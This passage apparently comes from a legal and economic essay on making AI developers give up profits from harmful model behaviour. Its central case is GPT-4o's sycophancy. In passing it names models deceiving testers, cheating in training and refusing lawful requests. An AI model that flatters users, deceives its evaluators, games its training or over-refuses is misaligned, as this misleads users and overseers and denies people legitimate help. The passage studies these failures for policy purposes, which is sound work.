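Users' approval influenced the reward signals, the A/B test and the final decision to release OpenAI's update. If developers made no profit from flattery, users returning more often would be a good reason to release a model only if something else, such as better answers, brought them back. Developers would therefore want a test for sycophancy to help them tell why users were returning.

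After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Removing the profit from flattery would make it easier for OpenAI to keep those promises during a Code Orange.

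However, taking only part of a developer's gain may not change its behavior. Suppose a developer can choose between no flattery, mild flattery and strong flattery, and has a 50% chance of having to pay.

| | No flattery | Mild flattery | Strong flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | $0 | $20 million | $48 million |
| Harm | $0 | $10 million | $400 million |
| Expected profit if it may have to hand over the gain | $0 | $10 million | $24 million |
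| Expected profit if it may have to pay for the harm | $0 | $15 million | −$152 million |

The possibility of disgorgement halves the profit from both kinds of flattery. Like a tax on profits, this doesn't change which product is the most profitable, so the developer still chooses strong flattery. If the court takes two and a half times the gain, the expected payment exceeds the gain for both kinds, and the developer drops both. Only the harm-based payment leads it to choose mild flattery, if the court can measure the harm.

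The result changes if courts are more likely to notice strong flattery. If the chance of disgorgement is 70% for strong flattery and 20% for mild, the developer expects to keep $14.4 million from strong flattery and $16 million from mild, so it chooses mild. That is an improvement in this case, but the same pressure could lead developers to choose manipulation that is merely harder to notice.

### Failures that earn nothing

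A gain-based rule can apply to flattery, manipulation and dependence when they bring in money and a law prohibits them. Even then, money may not be the only cause. Knox and colleagues list eight possible causes of harmful traits in AI companions, including commercial incentives, training data that contains the trait, and the lack of established norms for relationships with AI. One trait they discuss is that the relationship has no natural end. A free companion run by a charity could have the same problem, because software doesn't age or move away.

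Many other failures earn the developer nothing. The developer already has a commercial reason to fix a model that invents a court case or deletes a customer's files. A model might also deceive the developer's testers, or learn to get high scores in training by cheating. Customers don't pay for either failure, so a court would have no gain to take, except perhaps what the developer had saved by skipping a safety test.

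Tying accountability to revenue is also limited by timing, because a model can cause harm during testing or internal use, before it has earned any revenue. A developer might save a great deal by using an unreleased model for its own research, but those savings come from the model's ability to do the work, not from the flaw that makes it dangerous.

### Changing the price plan

A developer could try to avoid liability by charging flat fees. Cox's flat fees helped defeat Sony's vicarious liability claim, whereas payment for each prompt and output helped the publishers' vicarious claim survive in *Concord*. But Cox's case doesn't show that companies adopt flat fees for legal reasons.

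Developers seem unlikely to switch from usage pricing to flat fees on a large scale. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses that pay by usage, and with flat fees it would have to cover the cost of its heaviest users. A developer would not redesign its whole business to avoid a claim over song lyrics. A switch is more plausible for a small product with one risky use, such as an image generator that could sell monthly passes instead of credits.

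Bundling is cheaper and probably more tempting. Suppose a developer sells a companion mode as a $10 monthly add-on to one million of its ten million subscribers. Its sales records show $10 million a month from the mode. If it instead includes the mode in every subscription and raises the monthly price by $1, it earns the same $10 million, as long as nobody leaves. It then has no separate sales record for the mode, and ten times as many people have access to it.

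A court could fix both problems by measuring how much the behavior adds to total revenue, whatever the price plan. It could use either an experiment on renewals or the add-on's sales from before the developer bundled it. If neither exists, the court could start from the sales of the whole bundle, much as the EU's courts count every sale within the scope of a cartel. This would give the developer a reason to keep the risky feature separate. But it would also penalize ordinary bundling, which many customers like because it saves them from buying each feature separately.

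### Not measuring, or not keeping the records

Developers that fear liability may avoid measuring what a behavior earns, but they can also fail to measure it without bad intent. OpenAI's release process recorded how users responded to the new version but had no score for sycophancy. Other companies have lost evidence they did collect. In *Forrest*, the judge found Meta grossly negligent for letting data about its ad tools disappear.

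Tests meant to protect users can also become evidence against the developer. OpenAI published a frank account of its mistake, in which it disclosed that expert testers had felt something was slightly off. A company that expected a penalty of several times its gain if it knew about a problem might publish less, or tell its testers not to write things down.

One remedy is to penalize a developer less if it finds a problem and fixes it quickly. For example, it might owe only what it gained from the behavior if it removes the behavior within 30 days of discovering it, and three times that amount if it doesn't. This removes profit as a reason to delay and makes testing less of a legal risk. But the developer would also have a reason to delay officially recording the discovery, so the 30 days should start when an employee first reports the problem.

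### Giving the model away

A developer that charges nothing for a model has no sales revenue for a court to trace, but it may still benefit. Free users see ads and supply training data, and a popular open model can help sell cloud services or support. If a rule counted only direct payments, the developer could keep those benefits and owe nothing for the model's behavior. The EU partly avoids this problem by treating some uses of personal data as commercial activity.

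Avoiding liability probably wouldn't be developers' main reason for releasing models openly, since they have many others. Still, a rule shouldn't make it cheaper to release a model openly than to supervise it, because the developer can't then withdraw a flattering version in three days, as OpenAI did. Counting ads, data and related sales as benefits would help the rule cover commercial releases. If a model earns its developer nothing, only liability for harm or a safety duty based on the model's capabilities would have any effect.

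### Refusing lawful but risky uses

Hamdani's argument about over-blocking suggests that developers who had to pay for users' wrongs would refuse some useful requests along with the harmful ones. Disgorgement alone creates less of this pressure, because a developer that loses only its gain from answering a request is no worse off than if it had refused. The pressure grows if a court adds a multiplier or makes the developer pay for the harm.

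OpenAI's policy on adult content shows that developers sometimes refuse entire lawful uses. The company once supplied the model behind Replika, a companion app whose users often had sexually charged conversations with their chatbots. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some OpenAI employees worried about emotional dependence, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. In 2025, under heavy competition, it planned to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Liability wasn't clearly the reason for either decision, but the reversal suggests that competition limits how much a company will refuse.

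The legal standard for adequate safeguards that Hamdani proposes would reduce developers' temptation to make models refuse too much. Auditors could also count mistaken refusals, such as when a model refuses to answer a nurse's question about drug doses.

### Passing the cost to customers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a mathematical model to study who ends up paying for AI accidents. A developer sells access to its AI model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The companies pay for any accidents, for example when the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation. The decisions come in this order:

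1. The developer chooses how much to spend on safety training.
2. Each company bargains with it over an access fee.
3. Each company decides how much safety training to add.
4. The companies compete for customers.

Each company's cost for a unit of business, such as a booking, is

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

Here *n* is the amount of the developer's safety data and *k* is the amount the company adds. The exponent ρ is below 1 because a travel agency's own data is more useful to it than general data, and β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents. Safety training can reduce the part of the cost that depends on *b*, but it can't reduce *a*.

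A developer that pays nothing for accidents still has some reason to make its model safer, because the companies that buy it will pay more for a safer one. But the developer gets only part of the benefit through bargaining, so it may spend too little on safety. Competition leads the companies, in contrast, to generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

Now suppose that a new law makes the developer pay for accidents too. This adds a cost *a*ₚ that safety training can't reduce and a cost *b*ₚ that it can. Tsoy finds that safety spending, which used to depend on (1 − *a* − *w*)*b*, now depends on

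(1 − *a* − *a*ₚ − *w*)(*b* + *b*ₚ)

where *w* is the cost of running the AI model and 1 is the most that any customer would pay for a unit. The first bracket is the room for profit, which the new liability reduces. The second is the accident cost that safety training can reduce, which the new liability increases. Spending rises if the second effect is larger.

Suppose the most anyone would pay for a booking is $100, unavoidable costs are $50 and preventable accident costs are $2. The product of the two brackets is (100 − 50) × 2 = 100. If the law adds $1 to each cost, the product rises to 49 × 3 = 147, so safety spending rises. If it adds $5 of unavoidable cost but only 10 cents of preventable cost, the product falls to 45 × 2.1 = 94.5. Safety spending then falls because the law mostly makes the business less profitable, which leaves less reason to invest in it.

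In this model, a law that only moves existing liability from the companies to the developer changes neither safety spending nor profits, so it doesn't make anyone safer. The developer raises its access fee to cover the new cost, and the companies can afford the higher fee because they now pay less for accidents. The law may still help victims by letting them collect from a richer defendant.

Tsoy's model doesn't include payments based on revenue, but its logic applies to them. A charge on all of a developer's revenue works like *a*ₚ, because the developer owes it however safe its model is. A charge on the revenue from one harmful behavior works more like *b*ₚ, because it shrinks as the developer reduces the behavior. Where courts can measure attributable revenue, this is a good reason to prefer it to total revenue. A fine based on total revenue avoids most of the problem if it is imposed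 only after a court finds a violation, since a developer can avoid the fine by complying.

In the economic model, the developer invests more in safety when it charges a fixed fee plus the cost of computing than when it puts its whole markup on each token, because the token markup discourages use and leaves less profit to share. Switching to fixed fees might therefore weaken a legal claim without making the AI model less safe. Companies that rely on an open model generally end up with less safety training in total, since no provider is investing on their behalf.

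In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard never reduces safety spending, though a very strict one could make companies stop using AI or drive the developer out of the market. These results are theoretical and cover modest accidents such as toxic language and bad advice, but not catastrophic risks. The model also assumes that the competing companies are identical and that regulators enforce their rules perfectly.

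### Presumptions against missing records

A court could discourage developers from losing records by presuming a large gain whenever records are missing. The presumed gain has to be larger than the records would probably show. In the earlier retention example, the developer's true gain was $29 million. If a court presumed 5% of annual revenue, or about $94 million, destroying the records would cost the developer an extra $65 million. But if the true gain were $200 million, destroying them would save it $106 million. Australia's fallback of 30% of turnover is high enough to avoid that problem in most cases, but if it were a fixed payment instead of a maximum, it would be far too harsh on a company that lost its files by accident.

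The presumption should therefore apply only to records that the law required the company to keep. A startup with 5,000 users can't measure a half-point change in retention, so it shouldn't owe 30% of its turnover for not trying to. A judge should also be able to choose a lower figure if the company shows with other evidence that the behavior can't have earned that much.

### Logs of experiments

A duty to keep records works best if the records are cheap to maintain and don't expose users. Storing every conversation for years would build up a huge amount of private information, while a log of experiments would be much smaller. For each A/B test, the developer could record the versions compared, the number of users, their return and payment rates, any objections from testers and the reason for its final choice.

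For the GPT-4o update, such a log would have recorded the higher return rate and the tone team's warning. Regulators still couldn't have told how much of the increase came from flattery, because the update also changed ChatGPT's memory and gave it more recent data. They would also need a standard sycophancy score for every version, which the developer could produce in the kind of pre-release audit that Cheng and colleagues recommend. From large developers, they would also need an occasional experiment that changes only the behavior in question.

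Developers would more likely choose vaguer measurements than run fewer experiments, since they use A/B tests to find out which version customers like. The law would therefore have to list the measurements it requires.

### The larger of the gain and the harm

Charging developers the larger of the gain and the harm would make several of these distortions less useful to them. A developer can hide the gain from its companion mode by bundling it, but bundling probably increases the harm because more people get the mode. The same is true of free release. Developers could also be charged for the harm from false sales claims that earn nothing, which a rule based only on gain would miss.

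This design has two weaknesses. It gives developers more reason to refuse lawful requests, because they could owe more than they earned. It also fails when a court can measure neither amount, which is likely for flattery in a general-purpose chatbot sold at one monthly price. Limiting the rule to violations of specific bans would reduce the first problem. For the second, the experiment logs would matter more than the formula, because the court could not apply the formula without them.
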